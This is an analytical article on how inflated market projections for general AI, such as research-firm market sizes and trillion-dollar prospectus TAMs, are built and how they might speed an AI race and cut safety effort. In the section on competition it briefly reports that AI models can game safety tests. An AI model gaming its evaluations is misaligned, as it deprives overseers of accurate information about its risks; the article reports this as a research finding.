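# How inflated market projections for general AI shape investment races and safety incentives

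## Market projections, AI races and the claims that link them

Market projections for general AI estimate how much money artificial intelligence with broad, human-like abilities will or could earn by some future year. Research firms sell them, consultancies publish them, and AI companies show them to investors. They range from tens of billions of dollars a year to more than $30 trillion. One worry is that the larger projections may do more than mislead shareholders. By making the future market look enormous, they may draw money into AI, push AI companies into a faster race, and leave less time to make the systems safe. This worry combines several claims, and people who argue about it often have different kinds of figures in mind.

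### What counts as general AI

Researchers mostly use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Market reports start with a similar definition but also count much narrower systems. Roots Analysis' *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Market* describes AGI as software that replicates general human cognitive abilities, but divides the market into weak AI, strong AI and superintelligence. The firm finds that weak AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, makes up most of the sales, and calls strong AI "still largely theoretical". Its list of leading companies includes sellers of customer-service chatbots and medical-image software. Dhapte (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence Market*, splits the category into machine learning, computer vision, robotics, language processing and expert systems, the last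 of which businesses were already buying in the 1980s.

In market documents, "general AI" usually covers the AI that companies sell today, general-purpose or not, plus any more capable systems that come later. A reader who takes the label literally will think the firms that publish these documents have measured demand for a product that, by their own account, hardly exists yet.

### Four kinds of figure

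Market-size reports are paid reports that estimate a product category's annual sales now and in a future year. They usually summarize the growth between the two as a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that would turn the first figure into the second. It is calculated by dividing the later figure by the earlier one, taking the root for the number of years, and subtracting one. Roots Analysis projects that the AGI market will grow from $3.87 billion in 2024 to $116 billion in 2035. That is a thirtyfold increase over eleven years, and the eleventh root of thirty is about 1.36, so the CAGR is about 36%. Dhapte starts from a similar figure, $4.49 billion in 2024, but assumes a rate of 24.5% and arrives at $50 billion in 2035, less than half the Roots Analysis projection, because even small differences in growth rate compound into large ones over a decade.

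GII Research's *Artificial General Intelligence Market Size, Share, Growth and Global Industry Analysis* projects that the market will grow from $1.39 billion in 2026 to $1.85 billion in 2034, with a compound annual growth rate of 38.2%. Those endpoints imply growth of less than 4% a year. Growth of 38.2% a year would lead to about $18.5 billion, so the 2034 figure probably has a misplaced decimal point.

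The total addressable market (TAM) is the annual revenue a company could in theory generate if it captured all of the relevant market, as Nolan explains in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (2026). It is a ceiling, not a forecast, and it depends on how broadly the company defines the market. Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* gives two contrasting examples. Amazon's 1997 prospectus described a worldwide book market of $90 billion, which badly understated what the company would go on to sell. Uber's 2019 prospectus described a $5.7 trillion market for ride-hailing, which a Reuters columnist equated to nearly every journey in 175 countries, including those by public transport. The AI figures of 2026 follow Uber's example on a larger scale: $26.5 trillion for SpaceX's AI business, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion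 AI Market* (2026), and a reported $30 trillion or more for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Estimates of economic impact measure how much a technology will add to GDP or productivity, regardless of who receives the gain. A law firm might pay $20,000 a year for an AI system that saves it $100,000 of paid work. The AI company's revenue rises by $20,000, while the gain to the economy may approach $100,000 if the people whose time the system frees find other useful work. If competition then cuts the price to $5,000, revenue falls by three quarters but the gain to the economy stays the same. A technology can therefore have a huge economic impact with modest sales. Companies blur this distinction when they calculate their TAM from wages. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that for products that replace human work from end to end the TAM "is essentially the labor market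 for that work output". For the law firm, that TAM would include the full $100,000. Brunicki added that cheaper systems built on open-source models could easily erode Anthropic's share.

The last type of projection is a company's forecast of its own revenue, meaning the sales it expects, or tells investors it expects, in a given year. This forecast can eventually be checked against the company's accounts. Anthropic reportedly aims for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, less than a hundredth of its reported TAM. Brunicki expects serious investors to focus on the sales target.

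News coverage often sets all four beside annualised revenue, which measures the current rate of sales. A company that takes in $1 billion in a month has annualised revenue of $12 billion, whatever it earned in the previous eleven months. Anthropic calculates its figure by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscription charges, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The result was $81 billion at the end of October, while the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. Both numbers can be right because sales grew quickly through the year, but Anthropic cautions that the larger one is not a forecast.

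Even careful readers can lose track of whether a revenue figure is current or projected. In late September 2026, Axios reported that the annualised revenue of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October, the *Financial Times* put it near $50 billion and traced the higher number to attempts by OpenAI's own investors to compare it directly with Anthropic. A day later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. According to Dina's (2026) reconstruction in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, the $70 billion figure was used within eleven days both to describe current revenue and as a forecast.

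### Wrong forecasts and inflated ones

A forecast is mistaken if events turn out differently, and inflated if it was higher than the evidence available at the time could justify. An inflated forecast can still come true, and a careful one can be mistaken because of a recession, though people tend to treat the two faults as the same.

OpenAI's projection of early 2025 is a good test of the distinction. The news site The Information reported that the company expected revenue of $129 billion in 2029, after less than $4 billion in 2024. Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, pointed out that revenue would have to more than double every year for five years, and called this "fantasy". Doubling every year from $4 billion would bring in $16 billion in 2026 and $32 billion in 2027. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was already approaching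 $50 billion. Annualised revenue overstates what a growing company earns in a year, but OpenAI was still well ahead of that path. Nobody can say before 2029 whether the projection was mistaken. The strong start does not prove that it was sound when OpenAI made it, since that depends on what the company knew in early 2025 about its customers and its coming models. But it suggests that an absurd-looking growth rate is weak evidence that a projection is inflated.

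Better evidence of inflation includes inconsistent arithmetic, as in the GII Research figures, or a gap between a projection and independent forecasts from the same month. The forecaster's incentives also matter. *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a chapter from the US National Academies, warns forecasters to expect bias in data from sources with a stake in how people interpret it. An analyst can also check a source's track record using the forecast ratio, which is the forecast value divided by the actual value. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high. One such ratio is weak evidence of inflation, but a long run of them from the same source is much stronger evidence, because honest errors should fall on both sides of 1.

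A projection does not have to be accurate, or even credible, to change what people do. *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* defends forecasting on similar grounds, arguing that because nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate, it is better judged by whether it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. By the same reasoning, a forecast can also make decisions worse. Small investors may believe a TAM, as Brunicki expects many to. Professionals may treat it as a kind of mission statement and still want a share of the company. An executive who doubts the number may spend more anyway, for fear that rivals believe it.

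*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that ordinary hype runs in short cycles, while AGI is so loosely specified that excitement can last long enough to attract continuous investment. If so, investment continues partly because there is no clear moment at which an AGI forecast fails. Testing this causal claim would require some comparison with investment in technologies whose promises have deadlines.

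### From projections to safety effort: four links

The argument that inflated projections reduce safety depends on four claims: projections are too high, high projections raise investment, investment and a larger expected prize intensify competition, and competition reduces safety effort. Safety effort means the time, staff or computing power a company uses, or the delay it accepts, to make a system less likely to cause harm. Inflated projections are to blame only if all four claims are true. The last three could be true even if the first is false, since an accurate forecast of a very large market would intensify competition just as much. Inflated projections are therefore responsible only for the investment and haste beyond what accurate ones would have produced.

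**Projections are too high.** This claim can be tested against old forecasts whose outcomes are known. Scoring them can show how far and in which direction a type of forecaster tends to miss, though a record from other technologies may not carry over to AI. The hype cycle, a chart by the consultancy Gartner, shows expectations of a technology peaking, falling and then recovering to a plateau. Tests of it can show whether disappointment normally follows a burst of enthusiasm. The main rival explanation is that the projections are large because the business is large. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports sales for a single quarter that are several times the whole 2024 AGI market as estimated by either Roots Analysis or Dhapte. Those two estimates may have been too low.

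**High projections raise investment.** This claim would be supported if spending rose after a projection appeared, by more than sales, costs and interest rates can explain. Statistical studies can reveal such a pattern, but they have to rule out the reverse, that research firms raise their forecasts because they see companies spending. Anthropic's spending plans certainly depend on some expectation about the future. The company has committed itself to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages roughly $106 billion a year, more than its annualised revenue. It is unclear whether the expectation comes from published market figures or from technical progress, since managers and investors can see what each new model does and how customers respond. *Anthropic Files Its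 S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. People who follow model quality that closely may learn nothing from a market-size report.

**A larger prize intensifies competition.** In the study of races, the prize is what a company expects to gain by being first or leading, and a contest is a situation in which its chance of the prize depends on its speed relative to rivals. A large market does not create a contest by itself, and growth might even ease the pressure if many sellers can prosper. A larger prize intensifies competition only if companies believe that the leader takes most of the gain. At least one company has written something similar. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic claims in its October 2026 filing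 that its business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Mathematical race models can show under which assumptions a bigger prize leads to more speed, but not whether those assumptions are true. Researchers can vary the prize in experiments and watch how people react, but the stakes are usually far below those of an AI company. National rivalry could produce the same haste without any market forecast, because a government that fears another state's lead has reason to press its companies forward even if the commercial prize is small.

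**Competition reduces safety effort.** The most direct evidence is the record of company decisions to shorten tests, postpone releases, or reassign staff and computing power. This record can show what a company gave up and when, but rarely what it would have done with fewer rivals. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank commentary on the report of that name, describes a difficult trade-off between speed to market and thorough safety testing. It also notes that models can game the tests. A company might therefore cut back on testing because the tests are no longer informative. Even without competitors, a company has less reason to prevent the danger its speed creates, because part of that danger falls on other people. This hazard externality also leads to too little safety work.

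Belief in a mission is the hardest rival explanation to separate from the rest. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and its legal form obliges it to balance that purpose against shareholders' interests. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* sets out the accompanying strategic argument that a lab that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise labs that care less will set it. A company that believes this will hurry for reasons that have little to do with the size of the market, and may accept less testing than it would like in order to stay in front. From outside, it looks much like a company racing to capture a large market. The two should behave differently if rivals credibly slowed down, since the mission-driven company would then have a reason to slow down too, while the market-driven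 one would have a chance to pull ahead.

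## How market figures for general AI are produced

The research firms that sell reports on an "artificial general intelligence market" disagree even about its size in a past year, 2024. Roots Analysis puts it at $3.87 billion. Dhapte, writing for Market Research Future, puts it at $4.49 billion. 360iResearch, in *Artificial General Intelligence Market*, first gave $4.54 billion, then $15.17 billion in a later edition with the same product code. The firms then apply years of assumed growth to these starting figures, which multiplies the differences.

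### Reports that price an AGI market

BlueWeave Consulting's press release *Global Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Market Exploding 9X to Reach Whopping Size* (2024) gives another estimate, $3.18 billion for 2023. Because the forecasts end in different years, the last column below shows a rough implied forecast for 2030, calculated from each firm's own figures.

| Report | Starting figure | Final figure | Stated growth per year | Figure for 2030 |
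|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhapte | $4.49bn (2024) | $50bn (2035) | 24.5% | $17bn |
| Roots Analysis | $3.87bn (2024) | $116bn (2035) | 36.25% | $25bn |
| 360iResearch, earlier edition | $4.54bn (2024) | $26.65bn (2030) | 33.92% | $27bn |
| BlueWeave Consulting | $3.18bn (2023) | $28.66bn (2030) | 14.53% | $29bn |
| 360iResearch, later edition | $15.17bn (2024) | $169.14bn (2032) | 35.17% | $93bn |

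The later 360iResearch edition implies a 2030 market more than three times as large as the earlier one does. Their growth rates are nearly identical, so almost all of the gap comes from the starting figure, which more than tripled. The firm doesn't explain the increase in its public description of the later edition. The earlier edition divided the market into hardware, services and software, and the later one into models, platforms, services and tools. Dropping hardware should have made the total smaller, if anything. It is unclear whether the firm did drop it, because the later description still discusses processors, storage and networking equipment as part of the market.

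BlueWeave Consulting's numbers contradict each other. Growth of 14.53% a year would turn $3.18 billion into about $8.2 billion by 2030, while reaching the projected $28.66 billion would take growth of about 37% a year. The headline's ninefold increase matches the two dollar figures, so the growth rate is probably the mistake.

The firms are measuring different things, even though their forecasts for 2030, apart from the later 360iResearch edition, all fall between $17 billion and $29 billion. Dhapte splits the market among healthcare, finance, manufacturing, cars and education, and these five add up to exactly the whole market in both 2024 and 2035, leaving nothing for software development, law, retail or government. Roots Analysis includes many more industries and names banking and insurance as the largest customer, while BlueWeave Consulting and Dhapte both name healthcare.

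The lists of sellers are odd too. Roots Analysis leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic but includes Anki, a toy robot maker that closed in 2019. OpenAI's 2024 sales alone were about as large as the whole market Roots Analysis describes. Including the companies that most people associate with general AI would have raised the firm's starting figure.

None of the firms publishes enough for an outsider to reproduce its numbers. Dhapte lists the sources as "Primary Research, Secondary Research, Market Research Future Database and Analyst Review". Roots Analysis leaves its method to the paid report, and BlueWeave Consulting's release gives none. 360iResearch gives the most detail. It interviewed experts at technology suppliers and their customers, read technical papers and company documents, and checked its findings with practitioners. These are sensible ways to learn what businesses want from AI, but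 the firm does not explain how it used this research to calculate its $15.17 billion figure.

Some market reports also show signs of careless editing. Roots Analysis predicts fast growth in a "telepathy segment", evidently meaning telehealth. In a list of industry news, Dhapte writes that Google DeepMind appointed a "Dr. Jane Smith", apparently a placeholder name, as chief scientist in 2024, but Jeff Dean had held that post since 2023.

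Readers pay for these reports. 360iResearch charges $3,939 for a single user and $6,969 for a whole company, and the free pages with the headline figures serve as advertisements. A firm that sells to people thinking of entering a market has little reason to make that market look small. But the starting figures look too low compared with what the leading AI companies were already selling, which simple exaggeration doesn't easily explain. The more basic problem is that the numbers aren't tied to any company's accounts. GII Research, which resells the later 360iResearch edition, also offers the forecast mentioned earlier that starts at $1.39 billion in 2026. The 360iResearch figures imply about $27 billion for that year, nearly twenty times as much.

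### Inside SpaceX's $28.5 trillion

Company prospectuses give much larger figures. SpaceX sells rocket launches and satellite internet, and since taking over xAI in February 2026 it also sells the Grok AI models. In the prospectus it filed that May, it estimated its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, excluding China and Russia. Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, compares this with revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, which makes the claimed market about 1,500 times the company's sales. A month before SpaceX made the filing public, a Reuters report carried by The Star (2026) already included the estimate of $26.5 trillion for AI, of which $22.7 trillion was for business customers.

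SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names 41 outside sources for its market and industry data, including consultancies, the World Bank and a Grand View Research report on the size of the broadband market. It says some of the figures are management's own estimates. In *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, the financial newsletter capefearadvisors tried to rebuild each part of that total from these sources.

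| Part of the claimed market | Amount | Probable construction, according to capefearadvisors |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise applications | $22.7tn | The size of the world's digital economy |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4tn | Data-centre capacity in 2030, at 2025 chip rental prices |
| Satellite broadband | $870bn | 1.75 billion households paying $42 a month |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $760bn | 5.5 billion people paying about $11.75 a month |
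| Satellite mobile service | $740bn | 6.5 billion devices at $9.50 a month |
| Digital advertising | $600bn | Present world spending on digital advertising |
| Space | $370bn | A research firm's estimates of the space economy |

The monthly prices are the newsletter's own assumptions, so a close match does not prove that SpaceX used them. But any similar calculation that reaches $760 billion from AI subscriptions has to assume that nearly everyone over the age of ten outside China and Russia, including people in the poorest countries, would pay about the price of a streaming service.

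Enterprise applications make up 80% of the claimed total. The newsletter capefearadvisors traces their dollar value to the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body founded by Saudi Arabia and five other states, which measured the world's digital economy at about $22.7 trillion. That measure covers all activity that digital technology enables or significantly enhances, including online shopping, card payments, telecoms and streaming. According to the newsletter, research firms expect businesses to spend $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion on enterprise software in 2030, but it gives no references for those forecasts.

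The link to the digital economy is a plausible inference, because SpaceX lists the organization's report among its sources and the amounts match. If it is right, SpaceX would have failed to exclude China from its largest line, since the world's digital economy includes China's. SpaceX would also be counting telecoms and online advertising twice, because they are part of the digital economy and also have separate lines.

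The AI infrastructure figure depends heavily on the assumed rental price of chips. The newsletter's version multiplies the number of AI chips that data centres could power in 2030 by $3.33 an hour, the typical rental rate for Nvidia's H100 chip in 2025, to get $2.4 trillion. That rate was about $8 in early 2023. If it fell to $1.75 by 2030, which the newsletter describes as likely, the figure would drop to about $1.3 trillion for the same amount of computing.

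SpaceX also gives no year for the $28.5 trillion. Some of the probable inputs describe 2025 or 2026 and others 2030, so the total does not apply to any single year. Without a date, nobody will be able to check whether the forecast was right.

### Anthropic, Uber and WeWork

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was above $30 trillion. According to Nolan's account of that report, the company started its estimate from all the work that AI models could do, instead of an existing category such as business software. This was still a plan, and Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, wrote that Anthropic was "likely" to give investors the figure.

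The covers of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, give no market size. Anthropic may still have made the $30 trillion claim further inside the prospectus, where market claims normally appear. SpaceX put its own in the summary. The $30 trillion figure is best read as a newspaper's account of what Anthropic intended to say, and its method is known only in outline.

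Uber and WeWork made similar claims about the size of their markets when they prepared to sell shares in 2019. Nolan explains that Uber reached its figure of $5.7 trillion, often rounded to $6 trillion, by putting a value on the distance people travel worldwide in personal cars and on public transport. Axios gives a market of $1.6 trillion for WeWork, which rented out shared offices, while other accounts of the same filing use $3 trillion. WeWork later withdrew the filing.

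All four companies measured the market for the broader need behind their product instead of the market for the product itself. Uber went from taxi rides to travel, and WeWork from shared offices to office space. SpaceX seems to have gone from AI software to the digital economy, and Anthropic reportedly went from AI subscriptions to work. People do spend money or effort on these broader needs, but the figures leave out how much of it would ever move to the new product, and at what price.

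Market estimates this broad also overlap, and two companies cannot both win the same work. SpaceX's $26.5 trillion estimate for AI and Anthropic's reported $30 trillion add up to about half of world GDP, which Axios puts at nearly $111 trillion. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, so when a law firm pays Anthropic and Anthropic passes part of that on to SpaceX, the same dollars can appear in both companies' markets.

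### Economic output is a different quantity

Consultancies and banks have also published very large estimates of AI's economic effects, which news stories often quote as if they were market forecasts. In *Sizing the Prize* (2017), PwC estimated that AI could make world GDP up to 14% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be, a gain of $15.7 trillion. PwC attributed about $6.6 trillion of this to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to extra consumer demand, as AI made products better and more personal. McKinsey's *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (2023) estimated that 63 business uses could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years.

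Estimates such as PwC's $15.7 trillion measure economic output, so they include gains that never reach an AI company. PwC's figure could in principle prove correct even if AI companies earned only a small fraction of it, in which case most of the money would go to firms that do not sell AI.

These figures also compare the economy with one that nobody will observe. PwC's gain is the difference between GDP in 2030 with AI and GDP in 2030 without it. National accounts will record the first number, but economists can only estimate the second. So even after 2030, nobody will be able to calculate a simple ratio of forecast to outcome for this kind of figure.

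SpaceX's prospectus gives $7 trillion as the data-centre investment that AI will need through 2030. The figure comes from McKinsey and is a total cost over several years. Readers could also mistake it for the size of a market, especially when it appears beside an annual market of $2.4 trillion.

### From wages to revenue

A simple example shows how far a TAM built on wages can be from a company's sales. Suppose employers pay $1,000 billion a year in wages for some kind of office work, and AI could do 40% of the tasks. If tasks and wages line up, that is $400 billion worth of work. AI companies charge 10% of the wage for doing it, so their combined sales are $40 billion. A company with 30% of those sales earns $12 billion, or 1.2% of the headline figure:

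$1,000 billion × 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.30 = $12 billion

This revenue figure assumes that employers hand over every task AI could do. If they handed over only half, revenue would fall to $6 billion. The price matters even more, because competition can push it far down while the technology keeps improving. The next table changes only the price.

| Price as a share of the wage | Sales of all AI companies | Revenue at a 30% share | Share of the headline | Employers' saving |
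|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200bn | $60bn | 6% | $200bn |
| 25% | $100bn | $30bn | 3% | $300bn |
| 10% | $40bn | $12bn | 1.2% | $360bn |
| 2% | $8bn | $2.4bn | 0.24% | $392bn |

The AI does the same amount of work in every row. When it is priced at half the wage, AI companies and employers split the $400 billion equally. At 2%, employers keep nearly all of it, and AI companies earn a twenty-fifth of what they earn in the first row. The TAM alone does not show which row a company will end up in. That depends on how many rivals can do the same work and whether customers can get by with cheaper open models.

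Lower prices would also increase demand. For the company to earn as much at 2% as at 10%, customers would have to buy five times as much work. At current wages that would be worth $2,000 billion, twice the original wage bill, so most of it would have to be work that nobody pays a person to do today. This is possible, since a business that could never afford a lawyer to read every contract might pay a few dollars for an AI system to do it. Existing wages would then not limit the size of the market, and a TAM based on them could be too low.

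The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's reported figure of $30 trillion. If that figure already counts only work that AI could do, the 40% step is unnecessary, and a price of 10% and a market share of 30% would bring in $900 billion a year. A price of 5% and a share of about 13% would be enough to meet the company's reported aim of close to $200 billion by the end of the decade. A price of 2% and a share of 10% would bring in $60 billion. Because all three outcomes fit the same TAM, it is weak evidence about future sales.

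### The case for and against publishing a ceiling

Defenders of TAMs usually argue that a TAM shows investors how much a company could grow. A company whose product could serve only one small trade has limited room to grow, however well it performs. Defenders also argue that a large TAM does little harm, because the people who set share prices do not rely on it. Alex Brunicki, the venture capitalist Nolan interviewed, said that "sophisticated investors are going to build their own cash-flow models". These investors use a company's current markets, contracts and upcoming products to forecast revenue for about five years.

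Defining a market too narrowly can mislead investors as badly as defining it too widely. In 2014 Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued Uber at about $6 billion. He assumed that it competed for a world taxi and car-service market of about $100 billion and would win a tenth of it. Bill Gurley, an investor in Uber, replied that cheap and convenient rides would attract people who had never used taxis and would replace some car ownership. Damodaran later widened his definition of the market, and by 2015 his estimate of Uber's value was above $20 billion.

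Critics doubt that the largest figures are useful indications of scope. Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, told Axios that SpaceX's claim was "farcical". Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, pointed out that Anthropic's reported market is nearly as large as the annual output of the United States, and accused Wall Street and Silicon Valley of using such numbers to take money from unwitting investors. A ceiling equal to a quarter of the world economy excludes almost nothing, and it would be much the same for any company with a general-purpose AI model, so it cannot help an investor choose between them.

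Damodaran's main criticism is that when many companies point to the same large market, investors as a group pay too much for them, even if the market turns out to be as large as promised. In *The Big Market Delusion* (2020), he and the economist Bradford Cornell argue that founders and their investors each overestimate their own chances of winning. Each company's price may look defensible by itself, but together the prices imply more revenue than the whole market could supply. For AI, this means that an accurate forecast of the total market could still lead to too much investment if every company plans for a leading share.

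The defence is also weakest here. Professionals may well ignore the $30 trillion figure and build their own models, but each model still needs an assumption about market share, and the shares assumed in different models do not have to add up to 100%.

### What US law requires

US law does not require a company to make forecasts when it first sells shares to the public. If the company includes projections of its own performance, the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, call for good faith and a reasonable basis, and encourage the company to explain its assumptions. A total addressable market (TAM) figure mostly falls outside this guidance because it describes a market rather than predicting the company's results.

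The general rules against misleading investors still apply. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement contains a false statement of an important fact, or omits one that readers needed, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. The sums at risk are large. Anthropic's November amendment offers 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in all.

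A 1995 law gives companies that are already public extra protection from private lawsuits over many of their forecasts, if they attach meaningful warnings. The law excludes initial public offerings, so a company going public has to rely on older protections, mainly an SEC rule covering forecasts made in good faith on a reasonable basis and the courts' willingness to excuse forecasts that come with specific warnings.

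In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis and the omission makes the statement misleading. SpaceX's wording fits these rules closely. The company "believes" it has identified the largest market in history and "estimates" the size, and it warns investors "not to place undue reliance on statements of expected future market size".

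These rules may help explain why investors see many estimates of maximum market size but few revenue forecasts. If a company going public predicted $100 billion of revenue for 2028, shareholders could compare the prediction with its accounts two years later and sue over a shortfall. An undated estimate of a $28.5 trillion market carries much less legal risk but is also much less useful to investors.

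Before a sale goes ahead, SEC staff review each filing and can ask the company to support a claim or remove it. The agency does not vouch for the result, and every prospectus must state this on its cover. Dorothy Lund, a professor at Columbia Law School, told Axios that the SEC should in theory question exaggerated market claims, but that this was "very unlikely" in SpaceX's case. In 2024 the agency did settle a case against a small biotech company that it accused of misleading investors about its potential market and sales prospects.

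## How past technology market forecasts turned out

Researchers have checked old forecasts about computers, displays, weapons and household gadgets once the predicted year arrived. Their results give a rough idea of how far to trust a new projection for AI. The record is more mixed than the well-known failures suggest. Much of it concerns whether a technology arrived, which is easier to predict than how much money it would make.

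### How to score a forecast

A firm that forecast $20 billion for a market that reached $10 billion has a forecast ratio of 2. Over three years that is a serious miss, while over fifteen it is a fairly good result. To allow for the difference, an analyst can spread the error over the years between the forecast and its target date:

error per year = (forecast ÷ actual)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

A ratio of 2 between the forecast and actual market size is equivalent to an error of 26% a year over three years, but less than 5% a year over fifteen. If the forecaster started from the right figure, the forecast overstated annual growth by roughly this much. Often the starting figure is wrong as well. *Forecasting for Marketing* (Armstrong and Brodie, 1999) calls ignorance of the current level a major source of error. This problem probably affects the AGI market reports, which disagree widely even about the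 market's size in 2024.

Averaging the ratios of forecast to outcome can make forecasts look more optimistic than they were. If one forecast is five times too high and another is five times too low, their ratios are 5 and 0.2, which average 2.6. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios instead gives a typical ratio of 1, because the two errors cancel out.

Forecasts are harder to score when the definition of a market changes. IDTechEx's *Lessons From a Decade in Wearables* (2021) compares the research firm's 2016 forecast for wearable electronics with later data. Over those five years, the firm went from tracking 35 product types to 55. Its largest miss was in "hearables", such as wireless earbuds, because the 2016 forecast included little beyond basic data on headphones and hearing aids, and Apple launched its AirPods later that year. The forecast for this category was far too low if earbuds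 count, but keeping the 2016 categories fixed leaves one of the industry's most successful products out of the score.

Many studies avoid these problems by checking only whether a predicted event happened at about the right time. Their success rates are useful, but a rate of 40% does not show whether the forecasts were too high, or by how much.

### Old markets, new markets

Forecasts for established industries do reasonably well. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey*, which the marketing professor Steven Schnaars co-wrote, found that 80% of the magazine's outlooks were right about an industry's general direction over the coming year. The magazine's specific forecasts also beat a naive method on average in all five industries examined.

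Markets for new products are much harder to forecast than markets for mature ones. Researchers who tested the display forecasts of Techno Systems Research, a Japanese market-research firm, found them dependable for mature products but poor for new ones, where they often did not improve with time. Display Daily's *Forecasting synchronicity* compares two other firms' forecasts for a new display product, a film that improves the colours of a screen. One firm expected a market of $326 million by 2025, and the other $1.7 billion. Since the higher forecast is more than five times the lower, at least one had to be wrong by a factor of at least about 2.3, whatever the market turned out to be.

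Companies report the same pattern for their own products. *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks*, from a handbook of the Product Development and Management Association, describes a survey in which Kenneth Kahn asked companies how accurate their forecasts had been one year after launch. The average was 72% for cheaper versions of existing products, 47% for products in a category new to the company, and 40% for products new to the world. On the usual reading, 40% accuracy means that forecasts missed actual sales by an average of 60%, so a typical forecast ratio would be 1.6 or 0.4. The survey does not show whether forecasts were more often too high or too low. Its figures are also self-reported, and the one for cheaper versions comes from only 29 answers.

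### Schnaars's failures

In the mid-1980s, Schnaars and Conrad Berenson reviewed a sample of technology forecasts from the previous twenty years and found that fewer than one in four had come true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*. Schnaars's book *Megamistakes* (1989) gave a similar success rate of about 20%. Many of the failures were business forecasts with dates and dollar amounts. For example, Goodyear predicted in 1972 that moving sidewalks would be a $6 billion business in the 1980s, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book.

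A 1969 study for AT&T, quoted in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, predicted that Americans would be using 3 million picture telephones by 1985, at $5 billion a year. Customers liked the idea but would not pay for it. Schnaars argued that forecasters become too enthusiastic about a technology and forget to ask what it offers beyond the cheaper product people already have.

One objection is that many of the technologies he counted as failures eventually succeeded. *What lessons from Megamistakes continue to apply* points out that people now make video calls on phones and laptops, and that the forecasts were wrong mainly about timing. But a company that built a factory for picture telephones in 1970 would still have lost its money, because the product was thirty years early.

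Schnaars made an exception for computers, the only industry in which he thought extravagant predictions had consistently come true. He attributed this to decades of steadily falling prices and rising performance, with each improvement opening a larger market. AI depends on the computer industry, so the low success rate he found for technology forecasts in general may be a poor guide to AI forecasts.

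### Later retrospective studies

Several researchers have scored larger or more systematic collections of forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checked predictions Americans made in that period. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) covered 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested which features of a forecast make it more accurate. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extended that work to other subjects and to horizons of at least ten years. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) looked at predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020.

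| Study | Forecasts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | US predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations, made in 1967 for 2000 | Ratings by a panel | Under half |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | Timing within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 years or more ahead | Same | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 years or more ahead | Same | 37% |
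| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | A qualified, marketed or fielded system | 76% |

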